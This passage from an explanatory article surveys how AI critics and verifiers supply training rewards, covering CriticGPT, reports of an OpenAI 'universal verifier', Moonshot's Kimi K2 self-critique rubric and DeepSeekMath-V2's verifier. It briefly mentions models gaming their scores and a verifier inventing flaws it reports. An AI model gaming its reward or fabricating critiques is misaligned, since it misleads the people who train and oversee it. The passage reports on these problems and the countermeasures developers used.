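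In critic-assisted labeling, a trainer can reject a false criticism before it affects a label, but when a grader makes the same mistake during training, its score goes straight into the reward. People can still inspect samples, write the criteria or correct the grader later, but they don't see most of its judgments. Much of CriticGPT's purpose was to explain problems in a way that a person could follow, which a grader doesn't need to do.

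### Reports of a "universal verifier"

In the summer of 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had developed a "universal verifier", a language model that uses various sources to check and grade another model's answers. The technique would extend reinforcement learning to subjects where no program can test the answer. Press accounts linked it to GPT-5 and to OpenAI's gold-medal-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

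OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that a system of this name exists or how it works. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with three of the researchers, describes their approach as general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks. That description fits the reports, but it also fits many other designs. Even if the reports are accurate, the system is an automated grader, not a tool for trainers.

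### Critique as reward at other developers

Two Chinese developers have published more about how they turn a model's critical judgments into rewards. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for tasks without a definite answer, such as creative writing. The model writes several answers, then acts as critic by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria apply to every answer, some are meant to stop the model from gaming its score, and people write others for particular kinds of instruction.

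Moonshot tries to keep the critic reliable by updating it throughout training on tasks with checkable answers. Moonshot hopes that better judgment on mathematics, for example, carries over to essays. It also warns that its criteria may favor answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous. People influence this process through the criteria and the critic's early training data, but they don't compare the answers themselves.

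DeepSeek dealt with hallucinated problems more directly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a verifier reads a mathematical proof, describes any flaws, and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek first rewarded the verifier for matching human experts' scores. But a verifier could correctly give a bad proof a low score while inventing the flaws it described. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and included its assessment in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The second model was also used to measure that quality, so the true improvement may be smaller.

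The project also used a form of critic-assisted labeling. As the proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek ran the verifier several times on each proof and gave human experts the suspected flaws to review. The company found this more efficient than having experts search for flaws themselves, but it didn't publish a comparison of label accuracy with and without the verifier. It then had models check the suspected flaws too, and in the last two rounds of training, automated labels entirely replaced human ones.
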